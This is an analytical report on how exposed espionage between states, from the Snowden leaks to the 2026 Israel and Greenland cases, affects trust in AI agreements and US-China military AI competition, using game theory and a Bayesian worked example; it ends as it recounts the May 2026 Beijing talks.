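# How spying between states affects trust in shared rules and the military AI competition between major powers

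## Spying, shared rules and military AI: the background

Governments gather secret information about other governments, allies as well as rivals. Most of this work stays hidden. Some of it comes out, through a defector, a leaked file or a careless hacker, and the government on the receiving end then has to decide what to conclude about the other side. One line of argument about artificial intelligence starts from such discoveries and ends in a military build-up. It has four links:

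1. Exposure lowers trust. Exposure is the moment when spying becomes known to its target or to the public. Trust is a state's estimate of the probability that another state will keep to an agreement when it could gain by breaking it.
2. Lower trust narrows agreement on AI, because governments sign only what they expect the others to honour or what they can check.
3. States that cannot rely on agreements close their AI programmes. They direct or shield the work and keep its capabilities, methods or tests secret.
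4. Closed programmes intensify military competition, because each side has to guess what the other has, and a cautious planner guesses high.

Each link can fail while the other three hold. A government that always assumed its partner was spying learns little from proof of it. States that distrust each other can still reach a deal if they have good verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping it. A state may close its programme because it fears theft, whatever happens in negotiations, or leave it open because its companies want foreign customers. And a closed programme may not alarm rivals who think little of it. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding and the four were independent, the whole chain would have a 24 per cent chance. The links are not really independent, since one major scandal could strain several at once, but the calculation is a useful check on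 an argument in which every step sounds reasonable. Military competition can also grow without a spying scandal, so fierce competition is not by itself evidence for the chain.

### What counts as a shared rule

A treaty legally binds the states that join it, while a political declaration is a public promise without legal force. The eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that UN members endorsed in 2015 are of this second kind. Pawlak argues in *A UN Effect?* (2026) that their effect depends mostly on what governments do about them. Other expectations are unwritten, such as the expectation that allies will not tap the telephones of each other's leaders. Two governments may not discover that they never shared such an expectation until one of them acts against it.

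Customary international law is unwritten but binding. It grows out of what states generally do from a sense of legal obligation. Whether it contains a rule about spying is disputed, and the answer affects how spying changes trust in shared rules. Breaking a treaty is direct evidence about whether a state keeps its agreements, while disappointing an expectation is only indirect evidence.

### The legal position of peacetime spying

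No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime. *The Legality of International Espionage* reviews the Hague Convention of 1907 and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 and finds that they prohibit spying only when it targets diplomats. States may not, for example, open diplomatic bags or search a mission's archives. The study concludes that spying between states is lawful because the treaties contain no other ban and all states spy.

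The US government has held a more guarded version of this view. In his speech *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* (2016), Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the State Department, reasoned that customary law cannot prohibit outright a practice so nearly universal, but warned that a particular operation might still break some other rule. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, takes much the same position on cyber espionage. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, reproduces the Manual's Rule 32, which holds that such spying is not unlawful in itself but that the method may be. By the Manual's reasoning, an agent who slips into a country and plugs an infected USB stick into its systems violates its sovereignty, while a satellite that collects from orbit does not.

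The weakness in the argument from universal practice is that custom forms when states act openly and others accept or protest. *Why silence isn't always golden*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, explains that secret conduct does not count towards a customary rule because other states cannot protest against what they cannot see. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, goes further and argues that copying data from a server in another country violates that country's sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Lawyers likewise generally consider unauthorised overflights unlawful even when they cause no damage, and American officials said the Chinese surveillance balloon's flight in 2023 was unlawful.

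Terry's best support is the African Union's common position of early 2024, issued on behalf of 55 states, which treats any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on foreign soil as unlawful. Terry also counts China and Russia on this side because both objected to a clause on cross-border access to data in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. That is weak evidence that they support a rule against cyber-espionage, since Terry describes both as running massive cyber-espionage operations.

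Most governments that have published a view set a higher threshold. Visek (2024), *International Law and Cyberspace*, a lecture by the State Department's acting legal adviser, reviewed the statements of more than thirty states and found general agreement that a cyber operation must do a certain amount of harm before it violates sovereignty. France and the African Union were among the exceptions. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a paper from NATO's cyber defence centre, reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members had a position on record by early 2026, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most would not see a breach where the effects are negligible, and quietly copying files usually has negligible effects in this sense. The Government of Slovenia takes a somewhat broader view of what can count as a breach, saying that an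 intrusion that affects data essential to the work of government may violate sovereignty, depending on the case.

*The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) describes spying as a liberty that states have, but a weak kind of right, because no other state has a duty to put up with it. The target remains free to jail the agents, expel the diplomats and spy back. This description fits how governments behave. Lubin would also set limits, and would count spying for the benefit of companies as an abuse. The United States and China promised each other in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by cyber means for commercial advantage, and the G20 countries made a similar pledge that November. According to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, the prevailing opinion is that no binding rule has grown out of these promises. AI also makes it hard to separate spying for companies from other spying,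 because whoever copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model, and it can serve a company and an army equally well.

A government that spies on a partner nearly always breaks the partner's criminal law and usually violates its expectations, but lawyers can still dispute whether it has broken international law. Interface's *Cyber red flags* quotes a description of national-security espionage as "an implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted state practice". Concluding that a state that spies would also cheat on a treaty therefore requires a further argument. That argument may be good in some cases, for instance if the state had just promised to stop spying.

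### The security dilemma, and two games

In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even when none of them means harm. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the dilemma eases under two conditions, when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Cyber espionage makes the second condition hard to meet, because an intruder who has entered a network to read files may be able to sabotage it later, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder intended.

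*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 article, cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because the rival may then be easier to deter. It becomes a mistake when the rival responds and both sides end up poorer and no safer, or facing a more dangerous kind of war. The article gives the example of a military that automates its decisions to react faster. Others may feel they have to follow, until people no longer control the pace of the fighting.

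In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Trust doesn't help in a single round of this game, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race to take advantage of it.

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's image of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each side prefers joint restraint to racing, but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell is State A's and the second is State B's.

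| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two stable outcomes. If both states restrain, one that switches to racing gets 3 instead of 4, and if both race, one that stops alone gets 0 instead of 2. The outcome depends on what each state believes about the other. Let *p* be A's trust in B, the probability that B restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds.

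Because of that threshold, the amount of trust lost when spying is exposed is a poor guide to the consequences. In this game, a fall in trust from 70 to 60 per cent starts a race, while a larger fall from 95 to 75 per cent changes nothing.

The level of trust A needs depends on the payoffs. If restraining alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 0, perhaps because inspectors would give early warning of cheating, A would need a trust of only one-half. Jervis made the general point that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm. If racing against a restrained rival had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough.

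Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the major powers face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the premises of those who want to race, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed and put survival first. On those premises, they say, a state that races invites a pre-emptive attack, may lose control of what it builds, and gives its own rulers a dangerous amount of power. Winning is then worth less than joint restraint, as in the table. A leader who thinks that engineers can manage the risk of losing control, and that the rival will not dare to attack, will value winning more and see a prisoner's dilemma. The case for the trust dilemma is much weaker for more ordinary military AI, such as software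 that picks out tanks in drone footage, because winning that contest carries few of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. The objection is partly fair, because real governments restrain themselves by degrees, watch each other and adjust. The table is still useful for showing that distrust alone can produce a race that both states would rather avoid.

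### What military AI covers

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes military uses of AI ranging from recruitment and promotion to early warning. Five areas bear most on competition between major powers: targeting (finding and choosing what to strike); intelligence analysis; cyber operations; command support (software that helps officers plan and decide); and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. In practice, these areas overlap. According to Ferguson's opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ukrainian forces use AI to identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, mobile phones and hacked security cameras. This process combines espionage, cyber operations and targeting.

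Frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, have brought commercial laboratories into this field. Although these models are not weapons and may not have been designed with military use in mind, they have military and intelligence uses. A model that can summarise contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and the skills needed to repair software are close to those needed to break into it. Companies build these models, largely with private money, so a defence ministry that wants the best ones has to deal with those companies. This gives foreign intelligence services a reason to spy on the companies to learn what the ministry will have next year.

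In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Inspectors also cannot count AI systems as they count aircraft or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and each may think it would win a war. This uncertainty gives both a strong reason to spy.

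### Whether to call it an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that competition in military AI did not meet the definition of an arms race. It used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry rather than domestic forces. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 25. American defence spending on AI research and development was about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. The Center for a New American Security also called the fear of an arms race overblown and compared military AI to the routine adoption of computers.

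Those figures predate the current frontier models and the drone war in Ukraine, where, by Ferguson's account, Ukrainian drones hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026 alone. Ferguson uses "arms race" in the title without defending the term. Wallace's test still applies, though, and heavy drone use in Ukraine does not show that two major powers' budgets are growing abnormally because of each other.

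The argument has also moved from weapons to general AI capability. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, quoting the view that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction, that almost only Westerners promote it, and that the actual race is mostly between American companies. If that is right, the main pressure is domestic, and the contest fails Wallace's test because of its cause as well as its level of spending.

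As of late 2026, whether the United States and China are in an AI race depends on the technology. They are plainly competing in drones and the software that controls them, and Ferguson puts China ahead. It is not clear that both are racing to build superintelligence. "Military competition" is the safer term for the whole, and even the sceptics of 2021 accepted it. They also warned that militaries which believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing, whether or not the belief is true. Such beliefs have reached the top of government. *The three main doctrines* cites a journalists' account in which President Biden's senior officials privately described every move as calculated to keep China from getting there first.

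## What exposed spying does to trust between allies

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Some described American spying on allied governments. Allies are a useful test of how exposed spying affects trust, because they start with some trust in each other.

A government that finds an ally's microphone in its offices learns something about the ally's intentions, because people usually listen in secret when they do not expect to be told the truth. In *Judy Asks*, Dempsey (2014) asked a panel of experts whether the United States should spy on its allies. Cornelius Adebahr of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, answered that if the United States feels it has to do so, it does not trust them. Roderick Parkes of the Polish Institute of International Affairs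 thought the doubt was reasonable, because Germany was becoming a more capable and therefore less predictable partner.

In a trust dilemma, an ally's doubt is dangerous even if the ally isn't hostile. If Germany learns that the United States is spying on it out of doubt, Germany has to allow for the chance that the United States will race to build military AI as a precaution.

An exposure also reveals how much an ally can collect and from where. Opinions differed on how much of this was new in 2013. *The End of Hypocrisy*, an essay by Farrell and the political scientist Martha Finnemore that Farrell (2013) posted in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, argued that Snowden had revealed nothing really unexpected, since most experts already assumed that the United States bugged European institutions and monitored internet traffic worldwide. John Quiggin replied in a comment that the scale was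 at or beyond the limits of what people who followed the subject had expected. Both can be right, because a government may assume that an ally spies on it and still underestimate how thoroughly.

Farrell and Finnemore's main argument is about the gap between what a state says and what it does. The United States justifies the international order it leads by liberal principles, but does not always follow them. Allies used to overlook this because they benefited from the order and could complain in private. Farrell and Finnemore argue that leaks do their damage more through "documented confirmation" than through new information. Once newspapers publish a secret American document, an allied leader can no longer pretend not to know what it shows, and the leader's voters can see that.

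Leaked documents showed that the United States was spying on the Brazilian government and on Petrobras, the state oil company. Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage*, a post by Farrell, argues that Brazil's government very likely suspected this already but chose to ignore it because it wanted closer economic ties. After the leak, President Dilma Rousseff cancelled a state visit to Washington and made an angry speech at the UN General Assembly. Farrell thinks Rousseff would almost certainly have preferred to make the visit, but that going would have done too much damage to national pride and to the governing party's chances of re-election. If so, the exposure changed Brazil's policy without necessarily changing its government's trust in the United States.

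### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. With the payoffs in the earlier table, restraint is worthwhile only if trust is at least two-thirds. Suppose a government's trust in a partner is 0.8. It sees four chances in five that the partner is reliable, meaning that the partner would keep to an agreement on AI. Suppose also that the partner's spying is then exposed.

How far trust should fall depends on how often each kind of partner would spy in this way. Say that reliable partners do so with probability 0.6 and unreliable ones with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a new level of trust:

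(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 / 0.66 ≈ 0.73

The numerator is the chance that the partner is reliable and spies. The denominator is the chance that the partner spies, whether reliable or not. The result depends on the assumptions used.

| Chance that a reliable partner spies this way | Chance that an unreliable partner does | Trust after exposure | Does restraint still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
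| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | Yes |

How much the discovery of spying changes the odds that a partner is reliable depends only on the ratio between the chance that a reliable partner spies in this way and the chance that an unreliable one does. A trust of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the partner is reliable, and restraint needs odds of at least two to one. Cooperation therefore survives the discovery as long as reliable partners are at least half as likely to spy in this way as unreliable ones. If everyone spies, the discovery is no evidence about whether a partner is reliable.

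The kind of spying therefore matters more than the shock it causes. Many good allies probably listen in on each other's coalition talks. Few would do so after promising not to, so getting caught after such a promise would be much stronger evidence that an ally is unreliable. A government that expects its agencies to keep listening has good reason not to make that promise.

A second exposure, with the same chances of 0.6 and 0.9, would lower trust further, from 0.73 to 0.64, which is too low for restraint. This holds only if the second exposure provides new evidence rather than another document about the same operation.

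A government that already knew about the spying will have adjusted to it before the news breaks, but exposure can still end cooperation through domestic politics. Suppose voters' anger lowers the payoff from restraint by half a point, whatever the partner does. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 0.5 on average, against *p* + 2 for racing, and the trust needed for restraint rises from 0.67 to 0.83. A government whose trust stayed at 0.8 would now stop cooperating, which is roughly Farrell's account of Brazil.

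### How often good allies spy

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the example. *Spying on Friends and Foes* (Dictus, 2022) comes closest to a measurement. It studies the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary American presidents receive each morning. Dictus digitised the briefs from 1961 to 1973 and counted their positive and negative words by computer. Each observation in the study pairs one item of intelligence with one country. Allies were the subject of 12,756 of the 48,099 observations, more than a quarter. Reports on allies dealt more with politics and economics, and less with military matters, than reports on communist states.

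Dictus also found that the briefs used more positive words and more negative words about countries that were closer to the United States. Both effects are statistically clear but small. The study's estimates imply that an item about a NATO ally had about 5 per cent more positive words and 9 per cent more negative ones than an item about a communist state. The briefs are imperfect evidence of spying, because a report on an ally's coalition crisis may come from an embassy or a newspaper rather than from spying.

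To study spying in the other direction, Dictus used Pentagon records of 180 people involved in espionage against the United States between 1975 and 2008. The Soviet Union or Russia was the recipient in at least 73 cases, but the recipients also included Israel, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France, Italy and Greece. Dictus thinks the records undercount spying by allies, because both governments usually want to hide it.

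So the middle row of the table, where reliable partners seldom spy, seems the least realistic for ordinary political spying between allies. It may be realistic for rarer acts, such as stealing a partner's weapon designs.

### What other states conclude

An exposure also informs states that were not involved. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken international rules in two ways, contrary to the common view that it strengthens them by shaming violators. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a state learns that many others break a rule and concludes that breaking it would bring little disgrace. Under the "threat mechanism", a state learns of a violation that endangers it directly and breaks the rule in self-defence.

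The model has three states. State A may break a rule, a well-informed enforcer sees whether it does, and State B finds out only if the enforcer publishes what it knows. The enforcer publishes if publicity would make A comply, or if B would comply anyway. If A would keep breaking the rule despite publicity and B would follow its example, the enforcer does better to hide what it knows.

Carnegie and Carson tested this against declassified American records on other countries' nuclear programmes. US leaders hid violations when they thought a programme could not be reversed and was likely to prompt others, and otherwise shared what they knew. The records are good evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that publicity would have led more states to seek the bomb. Concealment also has a drawback in the model, because a state that knows the enforcer may hide violations will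 suspect some that it cannot see.

This argument applies poorly to spying on allies. Lawyers disagree about whether such spying breaks any international rule, and Carnegie and Carson themselves say that publicity has no meaningful effect where states already assume that violations are common. They add that norms may be most fragile when they are new. This suggests that news of a tapped telephone should do little damage to other states' faith in agreements, while proof that a state had cheated on a new AI agreement could do a great deal. The spy scandal most damaging to AI rules might therefore be one in which the stolen files contained such proof.

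Allies have their own reasons to keep spying cases quiet. In 1995 France expelled five Americans, including the CIA's station chief, whom it accused of bribing officials for information on trade talks and domestic politics. As Dictus recounts, the French ministries said they had never meant the matter to become public, and the State Department complained that the handling broke with the way allies had settled such cases before. The public record is therefore skewed toward cases that somebody leaked, since it misses those that two governments settled privately.

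### The cases since 2013

In October 2013 the press reported that the NSA had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's personal phone. Dover (2014) describes the aftermath in *The World's Second Oldest Profession*. President Obama had said in July that to find out what Merkel was thinking, "I will call Chancellor Merkel", and the official American position was now that he had not known about the interception. Merkel let it be known that she saw "a grave breach of trust". Germany, France and Spain each summoned the American ambassador that autumn, and in November Berlin called in the British ambassador over alleged eavesdropping from the British embassy.

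The German government asked Washington for a pact in which the two countries would agree not to spy on each other. Trenin (2013), in *Snowden's Geopolitical Revelations*, took the request as a sign of both frustration and idealism. By February 2014 the two governments had reportedly given up on a "no-spy" agreement. Merkel then proposed a European communications network that would keep traffic off American servers. The failure of the pact is hard to read as a collapse of trust, because Washington was declining to make a promise that its agencies might later break.

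Some of the anger in 2013 rested on a mistake. President Hollande called Obama to complain that the NSA had collected 70.3 million French telephone records in a month. Days later, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the French government had itself collected those records outside France and handed them to the NSA, according to Michael Cohen, a critic of Farrell and Finnemore whose reply appears in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell, 2014).

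On 30 May 2021, a group of European broadcasters and newspapers reported that Denmark's military intelligence service, the FE, had helped the NSA spy on leading politicians in Germany, France, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands (DW, *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel*, 2021). They also reported that the Danish government had known by 2015 at the latest and had forced out the FE's entire leadership in 2020. The NSA, the FE and the Danish defence ministry did not answer questions about the report, although the ministry said in general terms that "a systematic bugging of close allies is unacceptable".

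Peer Steinbrück, a former candidate for chancellor and one of the targets, called the affair a scandal. Patrick Sensburg, who had led the German parliament's inquiry into the NSA, was not surprised and said that secret services pursue interests, not friendships. In 2021, Germans learned mostly about Denmark's role. They had known since 2013 that the NSA had eavesdropped on Merkel, so the report added no independent evidence against the United States.

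In January 2026, a journalist at the weekly Die Zeit reported that Germany had done much the same. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had regularly listened to Obama's calls from Air Force One. heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay* recounts that the aircraft's encryption often failed and that the BND knew roughly a dozen of the frequencies it used. The United States was not on the list of countries the German government allowed the BND to investigate. The agency kept the transcripts in a single folder, which only its president, the deputy and one department head could read, and then destroyed them. It passed the findings to Merkel's office in general reports on American policy that did not name the source.

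Merkel reportedly did not know about the BND's alleged monitoring of Obama's calls. Her chief of staff, Peter Altmaier, ordered an end to spying on allies in 2014, after a newspaper reported that the BND had listened to Hillary Clinton. He probably did not know about Obama's calls either. The BND has neither confirmed nor denied the report.

The heads of government in Washington and Berlin supposedly did not know about their own agencies' spying. If that is true, the spying was weak evidence of what either leader intended. It was better evidence of whether leaders can make their agencies keep the agreements they sign, which trust also depends on. An AI agreement would require that control over laboratories and defence ministries as well as spies.

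A government sometimes joins its ally in denying that the ally spied on it. Pentagon documents leaked in 2023 suggested that American agencies had monitored the South Korean government's internal talks. According to DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026), Washington and Seoul denied it and jointly announced that the documents were largely forged, without specifying which meetings they meant. A government that expects to keep cooperating with an ally gains little by confirming that the ally spied on it.

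The Greenland case differs from the others because the target feared how the information might be used. The Danish newspaper Berlingske reported, from leaked defence ministry documents, that Americans tried in 2025 to obtain information on military sites, ports and airfields on the island. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Collected Information on Bases, Airfields and Critical Infrastructure in Greenland*, they asked Danish partners there informally, bypassing the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the military command. Asking is a mild form of collection, and Berlingske gave few details, but the information could have helped the United States plan an intervention on an ally's territory.

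In early 2026 eight European countries affirmed Greenland's inviolability in a joint statement, and several sent troops to the island. In the statement they objected to American tariff threats, which were public, so these steps should not be attributed to the spying. Farrell and Finnemore had already argued, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, that a president with no interest in ideals beyond nationalism would end the usefulness of hypocrisy. In Greenland's case, a leak could reveal little gap between American words and actions, and the words were already alarming to allies.

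In June 2026 several outlets, citing an anonymous source in the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that the Pentagon had raised Israel to its highest counterintelligence threat category. Israel had reportedly monitored senior officials who knew about American negotiations with Iran, including the envoy Steve Witkoff. The US government denied the reports and Israel called them "completely false". The German intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told DW that it did not matter whether they were true. He thought the US government had agreed to the leak to put pressure on Israel, at a time when President Trump wanted to end the war with Iran and Prime Minister Netanyahu did not. That is one expert's guess, but if governments choose when to expose spying, a scandal may be a result of bad relations rather than their cause.

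An earlier case involving Israel suggests that an alliance can withstand serious spying. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, passed secrets to Israel in the 1980s and received a life sentence. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, another member of Dempsey's panel, judged that the affair had only a limited effect on wider US-Israeli relations.

### Public anger and changed policy

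Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones* (2014) found that majorities in nearly every country surveyed opposed American monitoring of foreign leaders and citizens. The survey covered 48,643 people in 44 countries between 17 March and 5 June 2014. According to Adebahr, about nine in ten people in Germany, four in five in France and Japan, and two in three in Britain disapproved of American spying on their own country.

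The overall image of the United States hardly suffered. Pennington (2014), in *U.S. reputation survives spying revelations, poll finds*, reported that its rating stayed at 62 per cent across the 35 countries Pew had surveyed in both years. More specific beliefs did change. According to Wike (2017), in *Five Key Takeaways on Global Views of the U.S. and China*, in 22 of 36 countries fewer people than a year earlier thought the US government respected its people's personal freedom.

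The split is clearest in Germany, where opinion of the US government fell much further than opinion of the country. According to Pew figures reported by The Local, an English-language news site, the share of Germans who thought the US government respected personal freedoms fell by 23 points in a year, to 58 per cent, and confidence in Obama fell by 17 points, to 71 per cent. Favourable views of the United States fell by only two points, to 51 per cent. A year later, The Local reported, 43 per cent of Germans thought the US government respected personal freedoms, while half still had a positive view of the country.

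Opinion of a country can change quickly when people care enough. Only 30 per cent of Germans had a favourable view of the United States in 2007, and the share of Russians who did fell by 28 points between 2013 and 2014, as Washington and Moscow clashed over Ukraine. The spying scandal did not change America's general image that much, even in Germany.

Pew's surveys have no control group, so they cannot isolate the effect of the disclosures, but one comparison is suggestive. Confidence in Obama fell furthest in Germany and Brazil, the two countries where the press had reported that Americans listened to the leader's own phone calls. Pew measured this confidence by asking whether Obama would do the right thing in world affairs. Of Pew's questions, this is probably the closest to measuring trust in the sense of expecting a partner to keep an agreement, though it is still not a close measure.

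The public in the spying country restrained its government only weakly. Stokes, in *Trading Privacy for Security*, reported that 56 per cent of Americans found it unacceptable to monitor the calls of allied leaders, while 36 per cent found it acceptable. In Pew's 2014 survey, however, Americans leaned towards accepting eavesdropping on foreign leaders. The word "allied" may account for some of the difference. When the Chicago Council Survey asked in 2014 which countries the United States should spy on, half of Americans chose Mexico, 44 per cent Israel and 40 per cent South Korea, according to Helm, in *Intelligence Coup of the Century*. A year later, both Republicans and Democrats told the Council that spying was an effective way to achieve foreign policy goals.

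Governments changed less than their publics did. La Quadrature du Net's *Snowden revelations impact Executive summary*, which summarizes a multi-country review from about a year after the first disclosures, reports many diplomatic protests, parliamentary inquiries and draft laws but very few tangible reforms. Two-thirds of the lawyers and technology experts surveyed, from 29 countries, could recall no tangible measure by their government. Companies did more, for instance by adding end-to-end encryption. The review relied partly on experts' memories and looked for reforms of surveillance and privacy, so it would not have detected a government that had quietly begun to share less with Washington.

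Dover, also writing within a year of the events, expected diplomatic relations to remain largely unaffected, because the European governments that complained loudest ran full espionage services themselves. Dover saw much of the complaining as bargaining. Hollande hinted at a threat to the trade agreement the EU and the United States were negotiating, and the European Commission wanted to add "anti-snooping measures" to it and reopen data-sharing agreements. Members of the European Parliament called for a halt to the sharing of financial data. None of these demands and threats was yet a change of policy.

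Cohen went further and argued that the leaks were very unlikely to have lasting diplomatic effects. Allies depend on American military and economic power, and they had stayed in the alliance through the Iraq war and the torture scandals. Cohen quoted Robert Gates, then defence secretary, who said in 2010 that governments deal with the United States out of interest, "not because they like us, not because they trust us". Applied to the worked example, Cohen's argument implies that dependence on the United States lowers the trust an ally needs to cooperate. If the threshold were one-half, an ally whose trust fell to 0.57 would still cooperate.

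Farrell and Finnemore replied that the pressure would come from voters, who would not let politicians go back to acting as they had before. In a comment under the 2014 post, Farrell called this a "causal bet" and acknowledged that one could reasonably bet the other way.

The evidence that the Snowden disclosures damaged relations between states is mixed. Trenin thought that Brazil was the only country where they may have had a material effect, since Rousseff also chose Swedish fighter aircraft over American ones. Farrell and Finnemore wrote in 2013 that the American campaign to name and shame Chinese hackers was over, yet US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Their prediction of a major transatlantic confrontation over Europeans' personal data held up better. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under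 which companies moved such data to the United States, in a case that began when the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems filed a complaint based on the disclosures. Exposure therefore did undo a transatlantic agreement, but through a court and against the wishes of the governments that had made it.

Fear of exposure can also change policy before the spying is revealed. For decades, the CIA and the BND secretly supplied rigged encryption devices to more than 100 countries. Helm recounts that the BND left the operation in 1993 because it feared the political fallout if European allies found out. The CIA continued until 2018.

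Reactions also depended on what else a country had to worry about. In the summer of 2013, press reports named Japan and South Korea among the NSA's targets, alongside EU offices in Washington, New York and Brussels (PBS NewsHour, *Eavesdropping on Friends*). Easley (2014), in *Spying on Allies*, found milder responses in East Asia than in Europe and Latin America. Easley attributed this to domestic politics and concern about Chinese cyber operations, and saw the American programmes more as a case of "trust but verify" than as a breach of trust. The comparison is imperfect because the reports of phone tapping that caused most of the anger involved the leaders of Germany and Brazil. Still, it is plausible that a government with a dangerous neighbour more easily forgives spying by the ally that protects it.

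This evidence does not show that an AI agreement would survive a spying scandal as well as NATO did. Nobody asked the people in these surveys whether the United States would keep a promise to limit AI, and no such promise existed in 2013. An alliance also gives its members continuous, visible benefits through bases, exercises and shared warnings, so each can see that the others are keeping their commitments. An agreement to hold back a dangerous technology would provide much less of this reassurance, and its members would have more to gain from cheating in secret. It would therefore need more trust to begin with, and might end after a loss of trust that NATO can survive.

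Intelligence sharing would be a better guide to trust between allies than opinion polls, because it requires a government to act on its trust, but governments keep the volume of sharing secret. Some allies have recently sought AI and intelligence of their own, but this doesn't show how much spying damaged trust, because those governments were also reacting to tariffs and to the threats over Greenland.

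## What distrust has done to AI agreements

The United States and China have reached a few agreements on AI while accusing each other of spying. Their talks are therefore the best available test of whether lower trust narrows what states agree to on AI.

### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. They issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Two explanations for this outcome have little to do with spying. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion.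 Seth Center, who led the American team, thought China's scripted style of diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI.

The first substantive agreement came when Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Three days earlier, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA publicly confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies, stolen call records and intercepted the communications of some people in government and politics. This was one of the largest exposures of Chinese spying in years, but the two leaders still made the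 nuclear statement.

The statement required little of either side. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that detects an incoming missile or advises the person who decides. Neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

### Beijing in May 2026, and a summer of delays

The two governments held no official AI talks for the next year and a half. On 23 April 2026, shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American frontier models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate the visit. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible for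 such copying, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts.

Trump still went to Beijing in mid-May and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

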